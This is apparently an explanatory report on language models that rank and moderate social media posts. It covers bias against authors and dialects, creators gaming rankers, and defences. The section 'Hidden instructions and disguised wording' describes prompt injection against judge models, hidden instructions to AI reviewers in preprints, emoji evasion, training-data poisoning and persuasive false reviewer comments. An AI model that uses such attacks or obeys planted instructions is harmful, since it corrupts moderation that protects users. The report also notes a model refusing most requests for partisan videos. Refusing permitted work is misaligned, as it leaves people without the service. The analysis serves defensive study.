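In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million posts a day, the correction would recover the true total of 500,000 violations from the 1,445,000 flags. But the formula uses only totals, so it can't identify which 995,000 flags are wrong, and users would still lose the wrongly flagged posts. Pinterest uses its labels only for statistics, not to act against posts or users.

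Correcting an individual decision requires new information about that post, such as the missing context or a judgement by someone who would not make the same mistake. With the settings in Hu's test, the same model given the same prompt would nearly always return the same answer, so an appeal handled that way would usually fail. A model from another company is a better check, but the research on panels suggests that it would repeat some of the errors.

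Human errors are less uniform than a model's. If one reviewer in a hundred misunderstands a new slang word, about 1 per cent of the posts containing it get the wrong verdict, and a second reviewer will probably correct the mistake on appeal. If the platform's only model misunderstands the word, it may misjudge nearly every such post on the same day. The people affected will often have something in common, such as a dialect or a shared joke. A model that prefers machine-written text would likewise put the same writers at a disadvantage every time. A spammer who finds a wording that the model misses can reuse it across the platform.

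A model with a low average error rate can still misjudge nearly every post in a particular group. Suppose a platform gets 100 million posts a day, and 10,000 of them use an expression that the model always mistakes for a threat. These mistakes would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a random check of 1,000 posts would probably include none of them. The platform would have to search for such groups directly, for example by checking separate samples for each language or looking for sudden rises in successful appeals.

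## Which posts and authors the models favour

A language model that ranks posts from a short instruction has to infer what makes a post worth showing. In experiments published in 2026, models strongly favoured news and polarised opinion. They also favoured some groups of authors over others, although they were given only the text of the posts.

### Ten posts out of a hundred

For *Polarization by Default*, Pagan and colleagues sampled 5,000 posts from each of Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received 100 of these posts, chosen at random, and returned the ten it ranked highest. It saw no author names, like counts or information about a reader. The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash under six instructions. One said only "Rank these posts". The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, draw engagement, inform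 people or start a debate.

Three models, three platforms and six instructions make 54 conditions. With 100 trials in each, the models saw 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and picked 54,000.

A smaller model trained on tweets scored every post for polarisation from 0 to 1. The posts the models picked differed significantly from the full pool in 53 of the 54 conditions, nearly always because they were more polarised. The gap was largest (0.23) when the instruction asked for debate and second largest (0.21) when it only asked the model to rank the posts. Asking for informative posts still produced a gap of 0.15. Leaving the goal out of the prompt therefore doesn't give a platform a neutral ranking.

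The preference was about twice as strong on Twitter (0.20) as on Reddit or Bluesky (about 0.10 each). The average Reddit or Bluesky post already scored about 0.8, which left little room for the picks to score higher, while the average tweet scored 0.45.

The toxicity of the models' picks depended much more on the instruction. The table shows how far each model's average was above or below the pool's, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

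| Model | Asked for engaging posts | Asked for informative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.028 | −0.055 |

The average post scored between 0.08 and 0.19 for toxicity, depending on the platform, so the posts Claude picked for engagement were roughly twice as toxic as average. Claude and Gemini seem to have learned that mildly toxic posts attract reactions. A platform that asks a model for engaging posts may therefore favour toxic ones, as engagement ranking does, even without using click data.

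On Twitter, right-leaning authors accounted for 43.4 per cent of the pool and left-leaning authors for 17.9 per cent. On average, the models raised the left's share to about 27 per cent, a gain of 9.0 percentage points, and lowered the right's by 4.2 points to about 39 per cent. Right-leaning authors still had more posts among the picks, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the change when they describe it as inverting the platform's political make-up.

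The left's gain also depended on the prompt. It was 16.7 points with a request for debate and 14.4 with a request only to rank the posts, but there was no gain with a request for popular posts.

### How a model can favour authors it knows nothing about

A model can favour a group without recognising its members if that group writes more of the kind of post the model ranks highly. The same team tested this with better data in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), using 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own age, race, politics and other traits in a survey. The design was otherwise similar, with a newer Gemini model.

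The models again favoured posts about news and social concerns, as well as longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Under the bare instruction, about 60 per cent of the picks were about news and social concerns, compared with 35 per cent of the pool. These topics made up 49 per cent of posts by authors aged 65 and over, but 15 per cent of posts by authors under 25.

Suppose a pool contains 50 posts from each of these two age groups, with 24 news posts by the older authors and 8 by the younger ones. A model fills six of its ten places with news and four with other posts, choosing at random within each category. On average, the older authors get 4.5 of the news places and about 1.5 of the others. That is about six of the ten places, although they wrote half the posts and the model was not given anyone's age.

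In the experiment, when the models saw only text, the share of authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 points higher among the posts they picked than among those they passed over. The share of Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Black authors made up 8.6 per cent of the sample, so a drop of about 2 points means they got roughly a quarter fewer places than their share of the sample would suggest. The estimate for Black authors is based on only 86 people.

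Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features shrank the statistical links between authors' traits and selection by about a third at the median. The disadvantage for Black authors then remained significant only for Claude, while the advantage for left-leaning authors remained significant for all three models. Something else in the writing must account for the rest. It is probably not an explicit guess at who the author is, since Claude recognised only 17 per cent of Black authors when asked to infer race from a post, and the other two models usually refused to answer. But a model could still respond to features of the writing that it can't name.

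Hiding authors' identities therefore does little to remove the bias. When the models could already see likes and follower counts, adding authors' traits to the prompt also changed their picks only slightly. The counts mattered more and usually widened the existing gaps, adding an advantage for posts that had already done well to the models' preference for certain kinds of writing. The accounts behind the chosen posts averaged 57,000 followers when the models saw only text, and about 116,000 when they also saw the counts. A few huge accounts inflate both averages, but the increase is clear.

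### Do the models lean left?

The political results were different in the second experiment. Left-leaning authors gained 3.8 points, right-leaning authors gained 2.6, and centrists lost 4.9. The models seem to favour people with strong political views on either side, and the left somewhat more.

The difference between the two experiments probably comes from how the researchers determined authors' politics. In the first, two small language models read the profiles and posts of 279 authors and assigned a leaning only if they agreed. They left more than a third of the pool unclassified and labelled hardly anyone as moderate. The unclassified group lost 5 points, and it probably included many of the centrists who lost out in the second experiment. The second experiment used self-reported politics, which is the better measure, so the evidence that models penalise right-leaning authors is weaker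 than the first result suggested.

In the first experiment, R² was 0.055 for polarisation and 0.013 for political leaning. The polarisation figure would mean that polarisation accounts for 5.5 per cent of the variation in what the models picked. However, the conversion behind it assumes two groups of equal size, and the models picked only a tenth of the posts. With the formula from the second paper, 0.055 becomes about 0.02. The feed can still change noticeably when R² is small, as when the left's share of places rose by half.

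The polarisation score and the topic labels came from the same kind of tweet-reading model, so some of the apparent preference for polarised posts may be a preference for news. The first experiment also cut posts off at 200 characters, which could hide a qualification at the end of a longer post.

### Newer models, real viewers and engagement ranking

GPT-4o Mini and the Gemini Flash models are small and no longer current, and neither experiment involved a particular reader or a platform's own system. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. Automated accounts replayed the YouTube viewing histories of 97 Americans and collected the 30 videos that the site recommended at each point. GPT-4o Mini, the open-weight Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol then reordered those videos to suit the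 last ten the viewer had watched.

Most of the analysis covers viewers of right-leaning videos, because there were few left-leaning histories. The researchers measured how likely a video of one kind was to rank above one of another, so 0.5 means no preference. For videos that shared the viewer's leaning, YouTube's order scored 0.50 and the language models scored between 0.59 and 0.71. The next table gives the results for extreme or conspiratorial videos.

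| Ranking | Told only to personalise | Also told to diversify and demote extreme videos |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Two of the three models pushed extreme videos up the list. Newer models don't reliably avoid this, since Qwen3.8 did it and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Adding a few lines to the prompt reversed the effect but removed most of the gain in matching viewers' interests. By the researchers' measures, the results were still at least as relevant as YouTube's order, but those measures favour systems that read content, and YouTube ranks for other goals. The labels are also rough, because human annotators agreed with only 62 per cent of the classifier's extreme or conspiratorial labels.

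GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests when the prompt explicitly asked for partisan videos. That may be a useful safeguard, but a feed that relied on the model would need another way to rank posts whenever the model refused.

Engagement ranking is also biased. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. An AI agent operated each account according to one of 14 personas and browsed the For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. Left-leaning posts got no significant boost overall, and right-leaning accounts saw fewer of them in the For You feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews earlier audits of X, some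 from before the 2023 code release, that also found a boost for right-leaning posts.

Both kinds of ranking therefore tend to lift polarising posts, but they seem to favour different political sides. A platform that switched from one to the other might do more to change who benefits than to reduce hostility. This comparison is loose, because Morosini and colleagues studied X's 2024 ranker, and neither they nor Pagan and colleagues ran both methods on the same posts.

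### Preference for machine-written text

Language models also tend to prefer text written by a language model. In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*), Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models had to choose which to buy or recommend. For the products, GPT-4 first extracted the facts from the human advertisement so that both descriptions drew on the same information.

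Models might be right to prefer machine-written text if it is clearer. The researchers therefore also asked people to choose, without telling them who wrote each text, and counted the models' preference as bias only where it was stronger than people's. The table gives the results for text by GPT-4.

| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
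| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

For products, people leaned the other way. With text by the weaker GPT-3.5, the gap between models and people was also wide for products (66 against 29 per cent) but absent for films (56 against 57 per cent). The human comparison used only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

There is no clear evidence that models prefer their own text to other models' text, for example that Grok favours posts written with Grok. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices, allowing for some models writing more appealing text and some having a stronger general preference for machine text. Models favoured their own text over other models' text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly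 have detected an advantage of five points, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Machine-written posts may therefore do well with a platform's ranking model whichever company's assistant wrote them.

Newer studies disagree on whether models favour machine-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and model judges rated stories without knowing who had written them. People found the human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while the models strongly favoured the machine-written ones. But in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, models that didn't know the source showed no preference, choosing the machine's text 49.5 per cent of the time. They chose it 41 per cent of the time when a label said an award-winning AI had written it, and 61 per cent when a label wrongly credited a human.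 If X's ranking models could see the tags that X is testing for AI-generated posts, they might mark down the tagged posts regardless of quality.

Human reviewers can share this preference for machine-written text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people prefer human writing when they can tell which text is which, but otherwise tend to favour the machine's.

A preference for machine-written text can enter before ranking begins, when a system searches for candidate posts. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) traces the research on this "source bias" to Dai and colleagues, who found that search models place machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. One explanation is that machine text is more predictable, and that search models treat predictability as a sign of relevance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach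 Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that training examples can cause the bias by teaching a search model to rely on surface features that also separate machine text from human text. In that case, a platform could reduce the bias by changing the training data.

None of these experiments used short social media posts, so the size of the effect in a feed is unknown. X's "LLM slop" label works in the opposite direction, so a fluent machine-written reply could get a good score from one part of the system and a penalty from another.

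### Dialects and minority speech

Many Black Americans speak and write African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect (cited in *Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026). Later measurements show that the problem persists.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce the kind people prefer. The reward models matched human preferences less well on text in African American English than on mainstream English, by 4 per cent on average, and often gave the dialect text a lower score. The researchers compared the scores with people's own preferences, so the models were not simply copying the judgements in the test. A language model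 trained on these scores could learn to rate the dialect lower in other tasks.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Even after a passage in the dialect, the models preferred to continue in standard English. Grammar triggered this more than vocabulary did, especially the use of two negatives to express one, as in "ain't nobody". The researchers reduced the bias by adjusting the models' internal activations as the models ran. This worked about twice as well as the best of the alternatives, which included rewriting the prompt and further training.

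Moderation of the training data may be part of the cause. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that the filters used to clean this data disproportionately flag text by or about minorities as harmful and remove it. A model trained on the filtered data sees less ordinary dialect writing, so it is more likely to misread such writing.

These studies measure which text a model prefers or produces, not how often it wrongly removes a post. The difference could matter a great deal to individual users. Suppose a moderation model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of permitted posts in standard English and 0.3 per cent in a dialect. Someone who posts five times a day would get about two wrong flags a year in standard English and five or six in the dialect. If a platform suspends accounts after a few violations, only the person writing in the dialect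 is likely to be suspended.

Models can also fail minorities by missing abuse against them. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested open and commercial moderation models and found that they had trouble detecting subtle hate speech and implicit racial and gender bias. A platform could therefore remove too many posts by members of a group and too few posts attacking them.

It is unclear whether human reviewers would do better. In the Bluesky experiment described earlier, Chou and colleagues found that models matched the platform's labels on rude posts about as often as people did. That figure covers all authors together, so the models and people could have made their mistakes on different authors' posts.

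### Languages other than English

The evidence is weakest for languages with little written material online. CoPE's developers tested only English posts, as did Chou and colleagues, and Meta does not publish accuracy figures for any language.

Language models are likely to perform worse in languages such as Amharic or Burmese, because they learn from less text in these languages and platforms have fewer labelled posts for setting thresholds. Models may also apply rules written in English less precisely to idioms that have no English equivalent. But the gap could vary widely between languages, and newer models may have narrowed it.

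A high error rate in one language would barely change a company's overall figures. If 1 per cent of Facebook's removals were in a language where half of them were wrong, its precision of about 91 per cent would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. A platform that has let go of its reviewers in a language may also have nobody left to measure its accuracy there.

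## How creators and spammers adapt to the models

The experiments that tested which posts language models favour used posts that weren't written for those models. On a live platform, authors notice what spreads and write more of it. Some improve their posts, others imitate whatever ranks well, and a few try to mislead the model directly.

### Why a score loses its meaning

A ranker can only score what it can detect in a post, such as length, topic or tone. Readers also care about things that leave no such trace, for example whether a claim is true. In a simple form:

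Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Quality = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + u

Each x is a feature of the post, each w is the weight the ranker gives that feature, and each v is the feature's value to readers. The last term, u, is the part of quality that no feature captures. If raising feature 1 by one point takes c₁ minutes, each minute of work adds w₁/c₁ to the score. An author who wants reach will work on the feature with the highest ratio of w to c, which does not depend on v or u.

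Suppose original reporting has a weight of 3 and takes an hour, so it adds 0.05 to the score per minute. Clear headings have a weight of 0.5 and take two minutes, so they add 0.25 per minute. An hour of fact-checking adds nothing to the score. Headings therefore add five times as much per minute as reporting, even if readers value the reporting far more.

Ranking accuracy falls most when some authors polish their posts for the model and others don't. Suppose a post's score is its quality plus its polish, and the two are unrelated. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and polish of 0.5, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. If some authors then buy tools that polish their posts, and the standard deviation of polish rises to 2, the correlation falls to 0.45, although no post has become worse. If every author added the same amount of polish, the order would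 stay the same.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart described in 1975. If a model ranks posts by predicted replies, authors have to write posts that people (or bots) do reply to, which is why engagement bait provokes its readers. A judge model instead scores the text itself, so an author only has to write text that the model scores highly.

### Twenty rounds of writing for a ranker

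In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated many authors repeatedly adapting to the same language model. They studied generative search, in which a chatbot answers a question from web pages, and site owners rewrite their pages so that the chatbot will use them. The documents came from six domains (retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate), with 20 queries per domain and five to ten competing documents per query.

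Every round had the same steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. A simple statistical model compared the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as word count, headings, citations and similarity to the query. It picked the five features that best separated winners from losers.
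3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29 per cent of the losing documents to bring those features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions were to keep the facts and invent nothing.

The researchers ran the simulation five times, for 20 rounds each. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the winning features.

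| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between looking like a winner and being good fell in all six domains, on average from 0.12 to 0.05. It was already weak at the start, since even 0.2 would be a weak correlation. Quality itself hardly changed, except in books, where it fell, and retail, where it rose.

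To check whether rewriting alone caused the drop in correlation, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when authors aimed at the winning features. The debate comparison is the weakest because the two versions started from very different correlations, 0.009 with random targets and 0.104 with the winning features.

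The decline was also uneven. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and dropped to 0.060 by round 20. In retail, it fell almost to zero within five rounds and then partly recovered. The size of the decline depends on the round at which the simulation stops, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size. The documents did not become noticeably more alike, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenization.

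The simulation is a limited guide to social media. Its texts were product descriptions and web documents, the ranker had no information about individual readers, and nobody replied to anything. The simulated authors learned exactly which features won, while real authors can only guess. The ranker also never changed, whereas X adjusted its weights several times in 2026. These simplifications probably exaggerate the drift. On the other hand, the rewriting model was instructed to stay truthful, an instruction spammers don't give their tools, and an audit found invented facts in only 3.4 per cent of 3,472 rewrites. A model also assigned the quality scores, which had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings on a sample of 60 documents.

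### Guides, reply bots and payments on X

X's releases of its code prompted guides on how to get posts ranked higher. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026), published 15 days after the August release, advised musicians to put streaming links in the first reply instead of the post, end promotional posts with a question, and get fans to comment within 15 minutes. The advice about questions fits the published weights, which count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like. Houghton also writes that external links trigger automatic penalties, but the published weight for opening one is slightly positive. X may penalize links in some other part of its system, though the guide gives no evidence of this.

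Such advice also goes out of date quickly. Asking a question just to get replies was a good tactic in August, but since November a post that does this could get one of X's engagement-bait labels.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described bots that answer posts with bland commentary and often add a question to keep the exchange going. Their makers call them "reply guy" tools. On 23 February, X stopped developers from posting replies through its API, the interface that lets outside software use the platform, unless the original author had mentioned or quoted the replying account. Cubbins (2026) reported that enterprise customers and public utility apps were exempt and that other automated posts could continue. Cubbins predicted that scripts for spamming replies would "completely fail".

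In July, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that were automating replies with chatbots. Bier said most were posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI to build an audience and then sell paid promotion to technology companies. Some had used X's own Grok to write their replies. Bier also said that 99.99 per cent of spam on X had a financial motive.

Montti reports that one spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, or every four or five days, each time after X blocked the previous method. Bier also said that X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond, where Twitter would have let the same problem "fester for months". If every method had lasted 18 hours, the spammer would have had about 30 days of working spam in those six months. That is much less than if one method had worked the whole time, but blocking alone did not make the spammer give up.

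All the figures for the July campaign come from X, which did not publish how many automated accounts it missed or how many people it removed by mistake. If 1 per cent of the 42,000 removals were wrong, 420 people would have wrongly lost their accounts.

X also tried to remove the financial incentive for spam. In January it cut off apps such as Kaito that rewarded people for posting, and Kaito ended its reward scheme, according to BeInCrypto. In July it tightened its revenue-sharing programme. X would remove anyone who asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, and refer the account for possible suspension. X removed nearly 4,000 accounts from revenue sharing, a count that outsiders cannot verify. Bier also said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle, as Hutchinson reported. X would pay the original uploader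 of a copied video even if the copier had added a watermark or an introduction.

Payment rules have an advantage over ranking rules because a new account must first qualify for payment, whereas a spammer who loses reach can try again with a new account. But payment rules don't affect people who earn their money elsewhere, such as accounts selling promotion to AI companies or scammers who reply to posts about cryptocurrency. According to Digital Today, Bier conceded that no technology could solve crypto reply spam and estimated that 80 per cent of crypto activity could be bots. X responded by testing a setting that lets only an author's followers, and their followers, reply. The setting doesn't require judging the text, but it also blocks legitimate users outside that group.

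Other platforms are restricting AI-generated content in similar ways. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, YouTube limited payments for AI copies of other creators' work, and LinkedIn lets users report AI-written comments.

### Hidden instructions and disguised wording

Some authors go further and write text meant to make the model fail. In prompt injection, an author adds text that the language model is meant to treat as an instruction. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of judge models and security, several of which measured how often such attacks succeed.

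Maloyan and Namiot tried four kinds of prompt injection on five models acting as judges. The attacks succeeded 50 to 68 per cent of the time on average against open models, and 27 to 44 per cent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attackers who could tamper with the judge's instructions succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than those who could only write the text under review, which is all that users of a social network can do. These models are old now, and the rates for current ones may be lower.

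Another study in the review, by Raina and colleagues, found that judges that score a single text were easier to fool than judges that compare texts. X's reply scorer is the first kind. Judges that compare texts can also be fooled, though. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* revisits experiments by Qian and colleagues in which instructions inside one document led a model to rank that document higher (2026).

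The best-documented real cases of hidden instructions come from academic publishing, where researchers suspect that reviewers paste papers into chatbots. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, according to Indicator. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Unlike a researcher, who gains a lot from one favourable review and has a reputation to lose, a spammer gains little from any one post but can try thousands of times under false names.

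Attackers can also change the surface of a text without giving the model any instruction. In a study that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, adding emojis lowered the rate at which safety models detected harmful text by about 12 per cent on average, but one model's rate fell from 71.9 to 3.5 per cent. A platform that relies on a single model therefore needs to test that model, because an average across several can hide one that fails almost completely.

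A third type of attack corrupts the judge during training. Tong and colleagues found that poisoning 1 per cent of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's scores. Platforms train their models partly on the behaviour and past decisions of people they don't control, so they would have to watch for poisoned data, though the experiment did not use platform data.

### Coded language

People have long avoided moderation by replacing banned words with emojis, misspellings or code words, a practice called algospeak. The disguise has a cost, because readers may not understand it either. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the author's problem as choosing the amount of disguise, d, that maximises:

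U(d) × (1 − D(d))

An author who disguises a message to avoid detection does best when U × (1 − D) is highest, where U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the probability that the platform detects it. In an invented example, a light disguise that 90 per cent of readers understand and the platform detects 80 per cent of the time gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A heavy disguise that 20 per cent understand and the platform detects 10 per cent of the time also gives 0.18. A medium disguise that 60 per cent understand and the platform detects 40 per cent of the time gives 0.36, so it works best of the three.

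To measure how disguise affects the detection and understanding of misinformation, the researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each with seven methods at five levels of intensity, which made 700 texts. Seven language models had to decide whether each text contained misinformation and, in a separate test, reconstruct the original words. As the disguise increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and understanding fell in 33.

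Code words were the most effective way to avoid detection. Depending on the model, about two to four were enough to make it miss half of the statements. But after roughly one code word, the models could no longer reconstruct most of the meaning. With misspellings, GPT-4o-mini could usually reconstruct the original words, and it still flagged more than 80 per cent of the statements at the heaviest level of misspelling.

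The disguises that beat the detector were also the hardest to understand, which is fairly good news for platforms. But no people took part, and the test measured understanding by how well a model could recover the original text. Members of a group that shares a code will understand far more than an outside model does. The trade-off between evading detection and being understood therefore limits spammers and propagandists who want a mass audience much more than it limits a closed community.

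### False reports and false appeals

A group can also report other people's posts instead of changing its own. Platforms use reports as evidence, but these are sparse and biased. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites a 2023 British survey in which only 20 per cent of internet users had reported the last harmful content they saw. It also cites research showing that people are more likely to report a statement as false when it opposes their politics, even if it is accurate. When few people report anything, a small organised group can supply a large share of the complaints about a post.

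*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how false complaints affect a language model. It studies systems in which a model judges a post, a reviewer comments, and the model decides again. The researchers supplied comments that argued for the wrong answer. The table gives each model's accuracy on a set of social media posts before and after the comment that lowered it most.

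| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 22% |

Without hostile comments, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were almost equally accurate, so a test that left those comments out would not have revealed the difference between them. Merely contradicting GPT-5.1 lowered its accuracy to 81 per cent, and giving it a plausible argument did much more harm.

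Most of the models were easier to persuade that a harmless post was hateful than the reverse. On a second dataset, the most damaging type of comment overall cut accuracy, relative to its starting level, by an average of 70 per cent on harmless posts and 23 per cent on hateful ones. With such models, false reports would succeed more often than false appeals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, was easier to persuade that a hateful post was harmless.

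Lu and colleagues presented their comments as feedback from a reviewer, so a platform that clearly labeled complaints as coming from users might see smaller effects. They also did not test the effect of hundreds of people complaining at once.

### How well the defences work

The next table shows the results of several defences. The first four come from the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues. The last two come from Lu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 76 per cent to 22 per cent after the attack.

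| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven different models judge together | Hidden instructions succeed 10–19% of the time |
| One defence used alone | Attackers get past it 32–67% of the time |
| Flagging text that a model finds improbable | F1 score of 0.70–0.82 against short phrases that inflate scores |
| The same check against computer-optimised attacks | Misses at least 70% |
| Showing a comment that defends the right answer first | Accuracy recovers to 54% |
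| Asking the model to judge again independently | Accuracy recovers to 44% |

In the fifth result, when given both comments, Qwen called nearly every post hateful, including 92 per cent of the harmless ones. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

A simpler remedy is to rerun the model on the post without showing it any complaints. Lu and colleagues set their models to give consistent answers, so a rerun should return the original verdict. But the model would also miss what honest reporters know, such as the meaning of a local insult. A platform could use complaints to choose which posts to recheck, and include their arguments in the prompt only after a person has checked them.

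The committee's result is surprising given the evidence that panels of models share many of their mistakes. Maloyan and Namiot also found that attacks written for one open model worked on another 50 to 63 per cent of the time. A committee of very different models seems to help anyway, perhaps because an attack has to fool most of them at once. But it needs seven calls for each post, which a platform could afford only for doubtful cases. A success rate of 15 per cent is also high if an attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent.

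Training can make a single model harder to manipulate. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, trained one model to write ever better hidden instructions while another learned to give the same review with and without them. The second model resisted attacks better than static defences did and kept the ranking of papers closer to the original. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on 12 models and found that changing the judge's prompt template also altered robustness, by up to 40 percentage points.

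Ordinary program code offers a different kind of protection because it can check facts that don't depend on what a reply says. The text of a reply can influence the model in X's coordinated-spam check, but it can't change whether the thread's author has already answered the account that posted it.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Platforms often defend secrecy by arguing that published rules help spammers, and some evidence supports this. When X announced that creators would lose their payments for making three requests for engagement, it also revealed that they could make two without losing them. The most successful attacks on judge models worked 89 to 99 per cent of the time and came from researchers who could optimise their text against an open model. General-purpose attacks on closed frontier models succeeded less than half the time. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways,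 but access to the model probably accounts for part of the gap. A model's weaknesses also depend on the prompt template, so an attacker who can't see the template doesn't know which weakness to target.

Yet secrecy does not stop a determined spammer. In July, before X published its weights and much of its production code, Bier remarked that X's most persistent spammers knew its code as well as its own staff did. Someone with a thousand accounts can try ten wordings on a hundred accounts each and see which ones get through. Ordinary users with one account can't run such tests, so they learn a rule by breaking it.

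In May, long-standing users complained that X was suddenly treating their posts as automated. PiunikaWeb (2026) quoted one who thought X had changed its spam criteria and the system had "run AMOK". They could only guess at what had changed. During the July campaign, another user received a spam notice shortly after complaining about an app and wondered whether the two were connected. X reinstated the account about 12 hours after the user asked for a review. These anecdotes don't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show that honest people had no way to know what to avoid.

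Even when a platform publishes its criteria, people can misunderstand them, as they did with X's penalty for reports. Nobody has yet published a comparison of how much people gamed a platform before and after it released its criteria, although X could make one from its 2026 records.

Platforms would probably do better to publish what they forbid, with examples and penalties, and tell authors which rule they broke, while keeping their exact thresholds and prompts private and changing them often. European law already requires platforms to give reasons for many restrictions. X has done nearly the opposite. Authors can look up how much a copied link counts in its ranking, but X has not published the prompts that define slop for its models.

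## Who can inspect and contest the decisions

X publishes the weight its ranking system gives to a copied link, but an author whose reply has dropped out of view needs to know whether X limited the reply, under which rule, and how to get the decision changed. Researchers need data about thousands of such decisions to find out whether they disadvantage particular groups, and regulators need to see how a company tests its systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives authors, researchers and regulators some rights. In most other places, they depend on what a platform chooses to reveal.

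### What X shows its users

On 13 August 2026, X released a page called "Under the Hood" together with its code. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's stated goal of letting people find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the page at first offered only a file of totals for the past calendar month. A user could learn that X had labelled four posts, but not which four.

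In September X began to show when local law had reduced the visibility of a post or account, as Washenko reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026). The page also names the country that asked for the restriction, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026). Since 30 October it has listed individual posts with a visibility-limiting label, but only if fewer than 5 per cent of the account's posts in the period received that label. The account must also be at least a year old and have published ten posts in the previous month, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

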